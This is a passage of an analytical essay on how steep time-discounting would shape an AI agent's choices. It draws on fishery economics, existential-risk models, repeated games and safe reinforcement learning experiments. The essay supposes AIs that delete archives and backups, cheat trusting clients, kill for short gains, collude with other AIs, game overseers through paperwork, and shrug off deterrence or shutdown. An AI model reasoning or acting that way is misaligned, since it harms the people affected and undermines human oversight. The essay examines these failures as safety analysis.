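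Some of the resulting trade-offs are grotesque. The AI would painlessly kill one person if this doubled the welfare of three others for a single day, since each doubling is worth 0.72 days. It would be indifferent between killing a person painlessly and giving the same person one day of suffering as bad as an ordinary day is good. It would consider painlessly killing everyone on Earth only twice as bad as cancelling everyone's next day of ordinary life. Such an AI might still be very gentle from hour to hour, because it gives much more weight to immediate pain than to the years of life a person would lose.

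These results depend on the AI valuing a life by the welfare it contains. Its makers could instead have it count each death as a large fixed loss at the moment it happens. An immediate death would then count in full, but a death next month would be discounted as before.

### Risks that build up slowly

So far the catastrophe has been a single event at a known time. But many acts leave the world slightly more dangerous from then on, without making disaster likely on any particular day. For example, an AI might weaken a safety system or leave behind a flaw that somebody will eventually exploit.

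Suppose that an AI earns u per step in a world without danger, so that its prospects are worth uH. It then does something that permanently raises the hazard by ε, meaning that at every step there is a probability ε that everything ends. Saklakov handles a constant risk of shutdown by multiplying γ by the chance of surviving each step, and we can do the same here. The AI's prospects fall to u/(1−γ(1−ε)). If ε is much smaller than 1/H, the fall is close to

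ε·u·H².

(More exactly, there is a further factor of γ, which matters little when the horizon is long.)

An AI with a planning horizon of H steps counts the risk of a catastrophe only over about the next H steps, and counts only about H steps of the loss that would follow. Cutting the horizon from 1,000 steps to 10 shrinks each of these by a factor of 100, and so shrinks their product, the expected loss, by a factor of about 10,000.

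A hazard of one in a million per step, for example, reduces the expected discounted reward of an AI with a horizon of 1,000 steps by about one step's reward. An AI with a horizon of 10 steps loses less than a ten-thousandth of one step's reward, so it would accept the hazard for almost any convenience. Over a million steps, the chance of catastrophe is 63% for both AIs. The same formula limits how much reward either AI would give up to remove an existing hazard.

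If an act starts a hazard that grows by δ at every step, the AI's expected loss is about δ·u·H³, as long as the total probability of catastrophe within its horizon remains small. The third factor of H appears because a short horizon covers only the early steps, when the hazard has barely risen.

| Kind of risk | Approximate cost to the AI | Effect of cutting H from 1,000 to 10 |
|---|---|---|
| One immediate chance p of catastrophe | p·u·H | 100 times smaller |
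| Hazard permanently raised by ε | ε·u·H² | 10,000 times smaller |
| Hazard rising by δ at every step | δ·u·H³ | 1,000,000 times smaller |

Steep discounting therefore distorts an AI's view of slow risks far more than its view of sudden ones. This matters because some researchers expect slow risks to be important. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, contrasts a decisive catastrophe, such as an abrupt takeover by a superintelligent AI, with an accumulative one. In the accumulative case, smaller disruptions such as manipulation, disinformation and cyberattacks interact and weaken the resilience of markets, institutions and public trust, until a modest shock causes an unrecoverable collapse. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), which is about risks from incremental AI development, cites the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2002 remark that a catastrophe of this kind may take a long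 time to play out, but near-term choices may still determine whether it becomes inevitable. An AI with a short horizon could make such a choice while giving almost no weight to the eventual catastrophe.

Many small acts can also add up to a hazard that nobody would have accepted all at once. An AI with a horizon of 10 steps will permanently raise the hazard by one in 10,000 per step in return for 1% of one step's reward. If it judges each act separately and does this 100 times, it gains one step's reward in total and raises the hazard to about 1% per step. The world's expected remaining lifetime is then about 100 steps. With a horizon of 1,000 steps, the AI would accept an increase of at most one in 100 million for each of those gains, and 100 such acts would leave a hazard of one in a million per step.

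Even a patient agent gives less weight to further dangers when it already faces some. A background hazard of 1% per step reduces an effective horizon of 1,000 steps to about 91, because the agent expects to lose most of the later rewards. It will then accept additional hazards about 120 times as large as before. Lattimore and Hutter, as described earlier, start from a constant risk of dying and arrive at a discount factor. In *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons*, Fedus, Gelada and colleagues (2019) also go in the other direction and treat an agent's discount factor as a belief in such a risk. An AI with γ = 0.9 thus behaves as though it already faced a 10% chance per step that everything would end, whatever it did. A real additional risk of one in a million hardly affects its choices, even though the 10% risk that would justify this attitude doesn't exist.

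All of this assumes that the AI knows how much hazard it is adding, which is optimistic. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI*, a 2026 survey of AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own, notes that a small early error can grow into a severe failure much later, and that the harm is hard to trace to its cause. A system may also take needless risks and still finish its task, and the usual measures of success will not penalise it. An AI that learned from such measures could easily estimate ε as zero, and then no planning horizon, however long, would make it careful.

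Training can also lead an AI to neglect delayed harms, even if nobody gives it a steep discount rate. *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (2026) criticises developers' heavy reliance on quick signals of what users like, such as ratings of a conversation or a choice between two answers. Developers get these signals within minutes, while people may use the same system for months as a tutor, adviser or companion. If a habit of flattery pleases users today but makes their judgement worse over a year, the ratings reward the flattery. Training on these ratings alone gives the later harm no weight, whereas an exponential discounter would give it a tiny weight, so a large enough harm could still change its decision.

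## Irreversible actions taken for an immediate gain

Some harmful acts are profitable because they use something up. A forest owner makes more money this week by felling every tree, and a trusted adviser can earn more today by cheating every client at once. Economists have studied this choice for decades, mostly in fisheries, and have worked out when taking everything is the most profitable option.

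### The liquidation rule

Suppose a stock of size S grows at a rate r, and each unit sells for one unit of money. An owner who takes only the growth earns rS a year for ever. At a discount rate δ, that income is worth rS/δ today, while selling the whole stock brings in S. Selling everything is therefore better whenever δ is greater than r. (Both rates compound continuously here.)

The owner does better to keep the stock only if it doubles in less than one discounting half-life. An owner who discounts at 3% a year would keep anything that doubles within 23 years. An AI with a half-life of one day would keep only what doubles daily. Bacteria in warm broth grow that fast, but no forest or fishery does. If a fishery grows by 5% a year, all its future catches together are worth to the AI about one five-thousandth of what it would get by selling every fish today.

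The same sum gives the lowest price at which an owner would sell any steady income, whether or not its source grows. An owner who discounts at 3% a year would want about 33 years' income. An AI with a discount half-life of one day would accept anything above 1.44 days' income.

### When extinction is the most profitable policy

The simple rule assumes that the last fish costs no more to catch than the first, but animals usually become harder to find as their numbers fall. Clark (1973), in *Profit maximization and the extinction of animal species*, allowed for this and asked when a sole owner would still choose to exterminate the animals.

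In Clark's model, p is the price of an animal and c(x) is the cost of catching one when x are left. Small populations grow fastest in proportion to their size, at a maximum rate r. Extinction is the most profitable policy if the owner can catch even the last animals at a profit (p > c(0)) and the discount rate is far enough above r.

How far δ must exceed r before extinction is the best policy depends on the costs. If scarcity doesn't raise them, any excess is enough. If it does, leaving animals in the sea keeps the cost of later catches down, and the owner may stop short of extinction. Suppose growth slows steadily to zero as the population approaches the largest size its habitat can support, and the profit on each animal is proportional to the number left. The owner then keeps the population at a third of that largest size if δ equals r, at a sixth if δ is 1.5 times r, and at zero once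 δ reaches twice r. More generally, extinction is the best policy whenever δ is above 2r, p is at least c(0), and costs rise faster and faster as the animals become scarce. With a half-life of one day, δ is about 25,000% a year, so the distinction between r and 2r hardly matters.

Real populations also fluctuate with weather and food. In *Optimal Sustainable Harvesting of Populations in Random Environments*, Alvarez and Hening (2018) study a fluctuating population that would persist if nobody harvested it. The best policy is to leave the population alone while it is below a threshold size and take the surplus whenever it rises above. They prove that this threshold falls as the discount rate rises. As the discount rate approaches zero, the threshold approaches the one that gives the largest long-run average catch.

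Without fluctuations, the threshold can fall quickly as the discount rate rises. For a population that can grow by up to 10% a year and levels off at 1,000 animals, the threshold is 500 with no discounting, 250 at a discount rate of 5%, and zero at 10% or more, if catching costs nothing. Alvarez and Hening find that larger fluctuations raise the threshold, so the best policy is more cautious in an unpredictable environment. But they also quote a 1994 paper in which Lande, Engen and Sæther found that immediate harvesting to extinction is often optimal even at discount rates that would be safe in models without fluctuations. One possible reason for the difference is that an owner has less to gain by sparing animals that may die out anyway.

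*A Note on the Extinction of Renewable Resources* (Cropper, 1988) models an owner who gets diminishing returns from a larger catch and may find fishing easier when fish are plentiful. In this model, a high discount rate need not lead to extinction if the owner starts with a large enough stock. This is unlikely to restrain a very impatient AI. An AI that halves the value of a profit for each day it is delayed would hold a slow-growing stock steady only if each extra fish left in the sea raised every day's fishing profit by about 70% of the net value of a fish.

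Cropper also proves that even a patient owner can do best by driving a species to extinction. Some species have a minimum viable population, below which deaths outnumber births. Just above that level, numbers grow so slowly that the owner would wait a very long time for a worthwhile catch. If the owner can still profit by catching animals below the minimum, extinction is the best policy for a small enough starting stock, however low the discount rate. An impatient owner would drive larger stocks to extinction too.

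### Whether to pay for a recovery

Damage that people could repair may still become permanent if whoever controls the resource doesn't think the repair worth its cost. Suppose that rebuilding something costs a each day for T days and afterwards brings in an extra b each day for ever. An exponential discounter will pay for it only if

T < log₂(1 + b/a) half-lives.

If the daily gain after a repair equals the daily loss during it, the AI will make the repair only if it takes less than one half-life. An AI with a half-life of one day would spend a month on repairs only if the gain on each later day were more than a billion times the daily loss.

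*Renewable Natural Resources, Regime Shift and Hysteresis* (To, 2026) analyses this choice for a resource with a tipping point. Below a certain stock size, the resource grows at only a fraction of its normal rate. A planner who inherits a stock below that size can restore normal growth by cutting the harvest for a while, which To calls austerity.

Whether the planner restores the stock depends on how far it has fallen. One paper finds a second threshold, below the natural tipping point, set by the planner's own costs and benefits. The planner restores a stock above this threshold because a short period of austerity is enough. If the stock is below it, austerity would take too long, so the planner accepts permanently poor growth even though recovery is still possible. If the loss of growth is mild, there may be no second threshold, in which case the planner restores the stock from any starting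 point.

These results require a low enough discount rate. In one of To's examples, a planner with a higher rate inherits a healthy stock and harvests less for a time to delay its fall past the tipping point, but eventually lets it fall.

Recovery is harder still under hysteresis, where the stock must climb well above the level at which it collapsed before normal growth returns. If the difference between good and poor growth is large, the planner may not reverse even a tiny drop below the tipping point. To thinks hysteresis fits the cod fishery of the north-west Atlantic, which collapsed in the early 1990s and has not recovered to a sustainable level after more than three decades of restricted catches.

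A short horizon can prevent an overfished stock from recovering, as a small numerical example in *Stochastic Control up to a Hitting Time* (Chatterjee, Cinquemani and colleagues, 2008) shows. The stock has four levels, from nearly extinct at level 1 to recovered at level 4. Each season the planner can harvest, harvest less, do nothing, import fish or import fewer fish. The discount factor is 0.9 per season.

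A season at level 1 costs 300. Harvesting earns back 20 of that but keeps the stock at level 1 next season. Importing fish costs an extra 150 and gives a 60% chance of reaching level 2. The best long-run policy is to import fish at level 1, import fewer at level 2 and wait at level 3.

The planner then has a limited horizon, the number of seasons it considers beyond the present one, and makes a new plan each season. With a horizon of one season, it harvests the nearly extinct stock every time, so the stock never recovers. With the planner's own discounting applied, this costs 2,800 in total, compared with about 1,216 for the best policy. Chatterjee and colleagues simulated 200,000 recoveries for each longer horizon and found that the planner needed a horizon of at least 8 seasons to match the long-run optimum.

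The planner needs a longer horizon to choose correctly at level 2 than at any other level. With horizons of two to seven seasons, it imports fish at level 1 but waits for the stock to recover by itself at level 2. Importing at level 2 is only slightly better than waiting, and the advantage appears only when the planner counts enough later seasons.

All these planners have the same discount factor, so the ones with short horizons do badly by their own standards. Better planning would correct their mistakes, but it would not change the behavior of a planner whose discount factor is itself low. With the same costs and an unlimited horizon, a planner with a discount factor below about 0.61 per season harvests the nearly extinct stock forever, which is the right choice by its own standards.

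### What it is worth to keep a choice open

Often nobody knows what a resource is worth, but an owner who waits may find out. In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, showed that this gives people a reason to avoid irreversible acts. Anyone who only compares today's best estimates will destroy too much, because destruction can be postponed but not undone. Economists use the term "option value" for the value of keeping the choice open.

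Suppose an AI can clear a wetland for a gain of 10. There is a 5% chance that the wetland contains something worth 100, perhaps a plant with a medical use, and otherwise it is worth nothing. The wetland is worth 5 on average, so clearing it looks better. But suppose a survey will soon show whether the valuable thing is there. If the AI waits for the result, it has a 5% chance of gaining 100 and a 95% chance of clearing the wetland for 10, which averages 14.5.

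A delay shrinks that 14.5 but not the 10 available now, so waiting is worthwhile only if the survey takes less than about 0.54 half-lives. The AI would wait up to 12 years at a discount rate of 3% a year, but only up to 13 hours with a half-life of one day.

This limit depends little on the numbers. If the thing is worth less on average than the gain from destroying it, as the wetland is, the chance to learn more can at most double the value of waiting, so the answer must arrive within one half-life to affect the AI's decision. If the thing is worth much more on average than the gain, the AI will wait longer, but only by one half-life for each doubling of the thing's value relative to the gain, as with the break-even delay for other late harms.

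### Trust, archives and ecosystems

One paper suggests that the regime-shift model could also describe infrastructure, skills or any other productive resource that people build up over time. Public trust seems to be such a resource. Suppose an AI that advises savers earns 100 a day in honest commission. One morning it could steer all its clients into a worthless product and earn 1,000, after which nobody would use it again. An AI with a discounting half-life of one day would give up the business for 1.44 days' income, so it would accept this offer of ten days' income. An owner who expected to run the business for years would refuse. If the AI had already lost its clients' trust and needed a year of careful work to win it back, it would not begin, because no plausible income would be large enough to make up for being halved 365 times.

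A data archive doesn't grow back after it is deleted. If deleting it frees storage that the AI can use at once, the AI weighs that benefit against about a day and a half of the archive's usefulness. The fact that researchers might need the archive in ten years adds practically nothing to its value for the AI. An ecosystem combines several of these problems, since it may regrow slowly or not at all, it may have tipping points, and people may discover only much later what was in it.

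Making the AI more patient later would not reverse these losses. If its makers lengthened its discounting half-life, as the half-life proposal suggests, the AI would protect whatever remained, but it could not bring back a forest it had already sold.

### How far the comparison with a fishery holds

Clark's owner has the exclusive right to the fish, so any fish left in the sea will still belong to the owner next year. But an AI may share a resource with competitors. If several AI systems rely on the public's willingness to believe machines, a system that protects this trust may only leave more for the others to exploit, in which case even a patient system has little reason to hold back.

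In *Open Access and Extinction*, Berck (1979) studies animals that anyone may hunt. Whether they can die out depends only on how the minimum viable population compares with the smallest population that is still profitable to hunt. If hunting becomes unprofitable while the population is still viable, the animals survive.

An extremely impatient sole owner behaves in nearly the same way. Ownership protects a resource because the owner has an interest in its future, and steep discounting removes that interest. The owner keeps taking as long as the next unit covers its cost. Berck's comparison is therefore probably a better guide than the growth rate to what such an AI would destroy. The AI would leave enough of a resource for it to recover if exploiting it became too expensive before that point, but it would destroy a resource that it could strip completely with little effort, such as an archive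 it can delete with one command.

Most of these models also assume that the planner knows how the resource behaves. *Avoiding tipping points in fisheries management through Gaussian Process Dynamic Programming* (Boettiger, Mangel and Munch, 2014) tests what happens when the planner has to learn this from data. The planner gets 40 periods of records from a simulated fish population with a tipping point, and none of the records shows a collapse. The usual statistical criteria for choosing between models penalise complexity and tend to favour a simple model with no tipping point. The harvest policy based on that model drives the population to extinction.

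Boettiger and colleagues get much better results with a method whose predictions become less certain further from the observed data. This method performs nearly as well as a planner who knows the true model. The failure comes from false confidence, so a low discount rate would not by itself prevent it. A patient AI would still have more reason to collect better data first, since it would give full weight to the catches it might lose.

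Turning a resource into a gain also takes time. The owner in Clark's model can sell the whole stock at once, but a real fishing trip takes days and the buyer may pay later. An AI with a half-life of one second would not send out the boat, like the most impatient agents in the earlier example of the two branches. The danger is greatest when the AI can collect the gain within a few half-lives and the resource takes many more to recover.

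Finally, many irreversible acts bring no immediate gain. An AI that lets a tank of solvent leak into a river gains nothing from the leak, and steep discounting gives it no reason to cause one. But checking the valve takes time today, and if the harm to the river would come only next month, the AI has almost no reason to check.

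## Precautions and good conduct that pay off only later

Checking a valve, testing software, making backups and keeping a customer's trust all take effort or money today and bring a benefit only later. Steep discounting discourages all of them, but some much more than others.

### What an impatient agent will pay for a precaution

Suppose a precaution costs c now and saves s at every step, starting D steps from now. Adding up the discounted savings gives the most an exponential discounter will pay, so it buys the precaution if

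c < s·γ^D/(1−γ).

If the savings began at once, the agent would give up as much as H steps' worth of them in exchange, where H is the effective horizon, 1/(1−γ). A delay of D steps multiplies this maximum by γ^D.

For an AI with a discounting half-life of one week, a ten-week delay divides the value of a precaution's benefits by 2¹⁰, or 1,024. If a step is a day, H is about 10.6 days. A precaution that will save an hour's work every day forever, starting in ten weeks, is therefore worth 37 seconds of work to this AI today. An owner who discounts at 3% a year would value it at about 11,900 hours. If the precaution took one hour to put in place, the AI would do it only if the savings began within about 24 days.

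An agent can sometimes shorten the delay between a precaution and its payoff by waiting to act. If a bearing will fail on a known date and oiling it the day before would prevent the failure, even an impatient AI will oil it then. Steep discounting rules out precautions that must be taken early. Suppose the AI would lose 500 hours to the failure, and the only remedy is a spare part that takes an hour to order and ten weeks to arrive. The AI values the part at about half an hour, less than the hour it takes to order, so it doesn't order one.

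### Tests, backups, monitoring and research

Testing a product before release is unattractive to an impatient AI because it delays the release. A two-week test delays every benefit of the product by two half-lives, which removes three quarters of their value to the AI. Even if the test always caught and fixed a fault that would ruin the product on its first day, the AI would run it only if the chance of such a fault were above 75%. For the owner, who discounts at 3% a year, the threshold is about 0.12%. The AI would give almost no weight to faults that would appear months after the release.

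A steeply discounting AI has more reason to make backups than to take precautions that pay off only later, because backups protect from the first day. Suppose that each day there is a one in 1,000 chance that a disk fails and destroys 100 hours of work. Protection is then worth six minutes of work a day. The AI would spend up to about an hour setting up a permanent backup system, while the patient owner would spend up to about 1,200 hours. But if the AI can rent backup space for five minutes' work a day, it will do so at any discount rate, because it does the work and gets the protection on the same day.

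Monitoring is useful only to an agent that would act on a warning. The AI that would not order the spare part gains nothing from a sensor that predicts the failure ten weeks ahead.

Research into unknown risks fares worst. If a project takes a year to find anything, its value to the AI halves 52 times, falling by a factor of about 4.5 × 10¹⁵. Many of the dangers it might find would also be persistent hazards, which look small over a short horizon even after they are found.

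### A planner who buys safety for everyone

Economists have modeled the same choice for a whole society. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) is mainly about whether faster technological progress makes extinction more likely, but its model also shows how a planner's discount rate affects spending on safety.

In the model, technology grows steadily, and its level A is the most that people could consume. A planner lets them consume a fraction x of this and gives up the rest for safety. The hazard of extinction, or of an equally complete and permanent loss, is proportional to A^α·x^β. Better technology therefore raises the hazard, and giving up consumption lowers it. The planner discounts future welfare at any rate ρ we choose, with continuous compounding. A number θ measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. (Trammell and Aschenbrenner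 write γ for this number, which has nothing to do with the discount factor.)

At first, the planner may give up no consumption for safety, because people are poor enough that a little more consumption matters a lot to them, and the future that safety would protect is worth comparatively little. The hazard rises as technology advances. As people grow richer, they lose less by giving up a unit of consumption and would lose more in a catastrophe, so the planner starts to give up some consumption for safety. If θ is above 1, the hazard then falls fast enough that civilisation has some chance of never suffering a catastrophe. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this rise and fall the "existential risk Kuznets curve", after the economist Simon Kuznets, who proposed a curve of the same shape for income inequality.

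A higher discount rate ρ reduces the value the planner puts on civilisation's future. When θ is above 1, this value cannot exceed 1/(ρ(θ−1)), so doubling ρ halves the upper bound. Trammell and Aschenbrenner note that lowering ρ by some proportion affects policy and survival much as raising the level of technology does, so a more impatient planner behaves much like one with less advanced technology.

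Their simulation uses a discount rate of 2% a year and θ = 1.5. Year 0 can stand for 1949, which makes today year 75, when the hazard is about 0.1% a year. The planner starts spending on safety around year 100, and the chance of surviving forever from today is about 65%. The table below gives approximate solutions to the equations for higher discount rates, with their other values unchanged.

| Planner's half-life | Discount rate ρ | Spending on safety begins | Hazard at its peak, per year | Chance of surviving for ever |
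|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35 years | 2% | year 100 | 0.18% | 65% |
| 17 years | 4% | year 122 | 0.27% | 50% |
| 1 year | 69% | year 212 | 1.7% | 1% |
| 1 week | about 3,600% | year 341 | 22% | about 10⁻²⁸ |

The curve has the same shape at every discount rate, but steeper discounting makes it peak later and much higher. The planner with a half-life of one week eventually spends on safety, but almost certainly too late to protect anyone.

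If θ is 1 or less, a catastrophe is certain at any discount rate ρ, and a higher rate raises the long-run hazard. When θ equals 1, for example, the hazard falls only in proportion to 1/t, and doubling ρ doubles it.

The planner waits a long time before making any sacrifice, partly because of the model's assumptions. Trammell and Aschenbrenner say that the planner would start earlier if the first small sacrifices were extremely effective, though this would not change the long-run results.

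### How much to spend on the danger from AI

In the baseline case of *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025), AI has a 1% chance of killing everyone at the end of a ten-year period. Spending can remove at most half of this risk, and spending a full year's GDP would remove a quarter of it. Jones values an average American's remaining life at $10 million, or about 180 years of consumption, and gives no weight to future generations. His discount factor is 0.99 a year.

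The best policy in the model is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for the decade. Jones also ran 10 million simulations with other values for the risk, the effectiveness of spending, the value of life and the length of the period. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP, but in a third of the simulations it was zero, usually because the risk was small or spending did little to reduce it.

Jones doesn't vary the discount factor, but its effect is easy to calculate. The benefit arrives after ten years, so it is multiplied by the tenth power of the annual factor. If the value of a remaining life stays fixed, optimal spending under his equation is 11.4% of GDP at an annual factor of 0.95, 5.4% at 0.90, and zero below about 0.86. For an AI with a discounting half-life of one week, the danger is more than 500 half-lives away.

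The 15.8% itself looks too high. Jones estimates that removing the whole avoidable half of the risk is worth about 60% of one year's GDP, or 6% a year over a decade. Yet the model's recommended spending is 15.8% a year to remove only two thirds of that half. The March 2025 version of the paper seems to weigh the lives saved against one year of lost consumption instead of ten. If we count all ten years, the recommended spending in the baseline case is zero.

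Jones also gives a version with modest concern for future generations, in which the recommended spending is 29.5%. The same correction reduces this to about 5%, or to zero if the annual discount factor is below about 0.95. On these numbers, the case for spending depends heavily on how much weight future generations get.

The timing of the danger matters as much as the discount rate. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2025) calculate the share of consumption a society would give up every year, forever, to avoid various disasters after an AI takeover. The figures below assume that AI would otherwise raise economic growth to 30% a year and that utility is the logarithm of consumption. The last row extends their formula to a higher discount rate.

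| Discount rate | To avoid certain extinction in 100 years | To avoid a 10% chance of immediate extinction |
|---|---|---|
| 3% a year | 92% | 87.5% |
| 5% a year | 27% | 81% |
| 10% a year | about 0.2% | about 75% |

The right-hand column changes little because the society pays year by year, as with the rented backups. Impatience therefore reduces the present value of the later payments as well as the later benefits.

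A patient planner can accept more risk than an impatient one. Growiec and Prettner also consider a gamble in which AI causes either immediate extinction or permanent rapid growth. At 30% growth, a planner who discounts at 0.2% a year accepts up to an 88% chance of extinction, while one who discounts at 5% accepts only 34%, because the rewards of growth come late. This result depends on utility having no upper limit. With θ = 1.5, utility has a ceiling and neither planner accepts even a 0.3% chance of extinction.

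People may also become less willing to pay for safety when they learn how much danger they face. In *The Paradox of Doom* (2025), Growiec and Prettner argue that a greater risk of extinction reduces the incentive to prevent it. They reason that a person who might die soon has a reason to consume early, but someone who cares about their descendants can partly offset this by having children. Having children can't offset the risk of extinction, so a family of constant size should discount the future at exactly the rate of that risk.

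This is true of a small reduction in a large hazard, but not of a measure that removes the hazard. An agent with an effective horizon of 1,000 steps would give up about 500 steps' reward to remove a hazard of 0.1% per step, and about 909 to remove one of 1%. The argument could also apply to an AI. If it cares only about what happens while it is running, and expects people to replace it soon, it has a reason to skip precautions that pay off slowly, even if nobody has given it a discount rate.

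### Good conduct as an investment

An agent that behaves well often gives up an immediate gain to keep others' cooperation later. Game theorists study this choice with the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which two players choose each round whether to cooperate or cheat. If both cooperate, each gets R. A player who cheats a cooperating partner gets a larger amount, T, and the partner gets the worst result. If both cheat, each gets P, which is less than R. Suppose each player cooperates until the other cheats, and from then on always cheats.

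A player who always cooperates gets R in every round, worth R/(1−γ) in total. A player who cheats gets T once and P in every later round, worth T + γP/(1−γ). Multiplying both by 1−γ shows that cooperation is at least as good when R ≥ (1−γ)T + γP, which means

γ ≥ (T−R)/(T−P).

With T = 5, R = 3 and P = 1, the threshold is 2/4, or 0.5. Cheating gains 2 in the first round and loses 2 in every round after it, so a player cooperates only if the later rounds together count for at least as much as the first.

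Here γ is the weight a player gives to the next round, so it depends on how often the players meet. A threshold of 0.5 means they must meet at least once per half-life for cooperation to last. An AI with a half-life of one week would cooperate with someone it dealt with every day but cheat someone it dealt with once a month. Two AIs that exchange messages many times a second could keep cooperating even with half-lives of one second. Steeply discounting AIs might therefore be able to collude with each other but have little reason to cooperate with humans, who interact more slowly.

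Detection takes time too. If a player can cheat for k rounds before the other notices, the condition becomes γ^k ≥ (T−R)/(T−P). With the same payoffs, the victim has to notice within one half-life for cooperation to pay. A harsher punishment allows more time, but not much. Lowering P from 1 to −1,000 extends the limit to only about nine half-lives.

A steep discounter is hard to deter. For an AI with a discounting half-life of one week, a trial two years from now is more than a hundred half-lives away, and no realistic fine would be large enough to offset the discounting. Switching the AI off immediately would avoid the delay, but it would lose only its continuation value, which is about ten days' reward.

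Steep discounting also weakens promises of later rewards. To this AI, a million paperclips promised for next year are worth less than a billionth of a paperclip today. A risk-averse AI might prefer a modest, certain payment to a gamble on seizing power, but the payment would still have to arrive within its planning horizon.

### Paying the AI at once

People can respond by bringing the consequences forward. An AI with a half-life of one week gives an immediate reward its full weight, and a penalty tomorrow about 91%. Its operators could reward each inspection as soon as the AI completed it, or penalise a skipped one the same day. These incentives would have to make up for almost all the effort involved, since the AI sees so little benefit in the work. But for the precaution that saves an hour a day, the operators would compensate the AI for an hour's work and gain about 11,900 hours.

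Immediate rewards work only if someone can quickly tell whether the AI has done the job well. An overseer can see today that the AI has filled in an inspection report, but may learn only in ten weeks whether it looked at the valve. The AI gives a penalty that far away less than a thousandth of the weight of an immediate one. Immediate rewards therefore encourage whatever the overseer can check immediately, which may be only the paperwork. Other people can also use them to influence the AI, so a criminal who rewards it immediately can win it over from an employer who offers far more next month.

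People can also take the precautions themselves by running the backups, paying for the research and refusing to release a product until it passes its tests. The AI's impatience then matters less, because these decisions no longer depend on its discount rate. But people have to know which precautions they need, and an AI that gives no weight to next year's dangers has little reason to mention them unless someone asks and promptly rewards the answer. Even patient people don't always pay for safety. Growiec and Prettner cite an estimate that the world spent about $50 million on reducing catastrophic risks from AI in 2020, while spending on making AI more capable ran into billions.

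People would also have to protect the backups they bought, because an AI short of disk space might delete them, just as it might delete an archive.

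## What experiments with learning agents and language models show

The most relevant experiments come from robotics and from tests of language models. Each kind checks part of the reasoning, but neither involves a capable AI with a steep discount rate.

### How far ahead an agent must look

*Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (Thomas, Luo and Ma, 2022) argues that an agent usually needs to look only a short way ahead to avoid accidents. A speeding car, for example, may be certain to hit a pedestrian well before it reaches them, because it can no longer stop in time, but the driver never has to look further ahead than the time it takes to stop. The paper calls a state irrecoverable if it is not yet an accident but every possible sequence of actions leads to one, and it assumes that an irrecoverable state always leads to an accident within a fixed number of steps, N.

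Their agent discounts, so the penalty for an accident has to be large enough to survive N steps of discounting. In the worst case, a dangerous action earns the highest possible reward, r_max, for N steps and then costs a penalty C at every step for ever. A safe action earns at least the lowest reward, r_min, for ever. The safe action is therefore better whenever

C > (r_max − r_min)/γ^N − r_max.

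Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1 and N is 10. With γ = 0.99, the value Thomas and colleagues used, a penalty of just over 0.1 per step is enough. With γ = 0.5, the penalty must exceed 1,023, and if the accident takes 100 steps to happen, it must exceed 10³⁰. Designers who knew the delay could in principle raise the penalty to match, but an agent with a penalty of 10³⁰ would also refuse a one in 10²⁰ risk of an immediate accident and might never move.

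Thomas and colleagues tested the method on four simulated robots that earned rewards for moving forward. A violation meant falling over for three of the robots and touching the ground with its head for the fourth. The method earned similar or better rewards than several competing methods, with a fraction of the violations. Look-aheads of 5 and 10 steps both worked, and 10 was slightly better. However, the assumption about N excludes the catastrophes that matter most here, in which the last chance to prevent the harm passes long before the harm appears.

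Anderson, Chaudhuri and Dillig (2022), in *Guiding Safe Exploration with Weakest Preconditions*, varied the look-ahead more widely. Their agent learns to predict the next step of its environment. Before each action, a "shield" checks whether the agent could still avoid unsafe states for a set number of steps if it took that action. If not, the shield substitutes the most similar action that passes the check. They counted how often the agent entered an unsafe state while training on ten simulated tasks, such as cruise control and steering a robot around an obstacle.

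Looking only one step ahead gave poor safety in most tasks, because an agent that notices danger so late may have no safe action left. In one obstacle task, violations fell steadily as the look-ahead grew. But very long look-aheads led to more violations in several tasks, including cruise control, because prediction errors accumulate with every step until the shield cannot find a plan that passes its check. It then switches to a simple backup controller, which is not always safe. A look-ahead of five steps worked well in most tasks.

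Anderson and colleagues also compared their five-step shield with a standard algorithm for learning under constraints and with a method that trained a neural network to estimate the long-term danger of each action. The table gives the violations in five of the ten tasks.

| Task | Standard algorithm | Estimate of long-term danger | Five-step shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacle | 708 | 124 | 2 |
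| Mountain car | 2,374 | 2,389 | 6 |
| Pendulum | 1,933 | 2,610 | 1,211 |
| Cruise control | 684 | 137 | 286 |
| Second obstacle task | 5,592 | 1,773 | 1,861 |

Over all ten tasks, the shield reduced violations by an average of 89% compared with the standard algorithm and 73% compared with the danger estimate. It did worse than the danger estimate in three tasks, two of which are in the last rows of the table. Anderson and colleagues suggest that the shield may have missed violations more than five steps ahead, which would make this a small, real case of harm going undetected because it lay beyond a short horizon. They say the shield's crude approximation of the environment could also explain the results.

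### Newer robots, longer look-aheads

Those results are four years old and come from small simulated tasks. Experiments from 2026 with more realistic robots show a similar pattern, though the best look-ahead differs.

Ju, Peters and Arenz (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields*, trained a simulated four-legged robot on flat ground, then tested it under stronger shoves on both flat and uneven ground. A neural network estimated whether the robot would stay upright for a given number of steps, and a shield adjusted the robot's movements when the estimate was unfavorable. Looking 25 steps ahead, or half a second, gave the best balance between safety and performance. Shorter look-aheads missed falls that took several steps to develop. With 50 steps, the network was harder to train and became too cautious in unfamiliar conditions.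 The shield then interfered so often that the robot earned less reward and sometimes completed fewer runs.

*Integrating Flow Matching and Model Predictive Control for Safe Robot Navigation* (2026) reports another test, in which a controller had to steer a robot past obstacles. When the controller planned up to 1.8 seconds ahead, it sometimes failed to find a workable route. It was more reliable at 2.2 seconds. At 3.8 seconds, it succeeded in every trial for all but one combination of obstacles and replanning method, and in nine out of ten trials for that one.

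Looking further ahead is sometimes neither sufficient nor necessary for safety. In *Recovery-Guided Model-Based Diffusion for Safety-Critical Legged Locomotion* (2026), a legged robot had to keep two centimetres away from obstacles in 50 random scenarios. An existing planner reacted too late when it looked 10 or 20 steps ahead. At 50 steps, it kept the required distance in only 22% of trials and needed far more computing. The paper's method looked only 10 steps ahead but rejected unsafe plans, and it had no collisions. When the researchers replaced the rejection with a penalty, the robot collided in 20% of trials.

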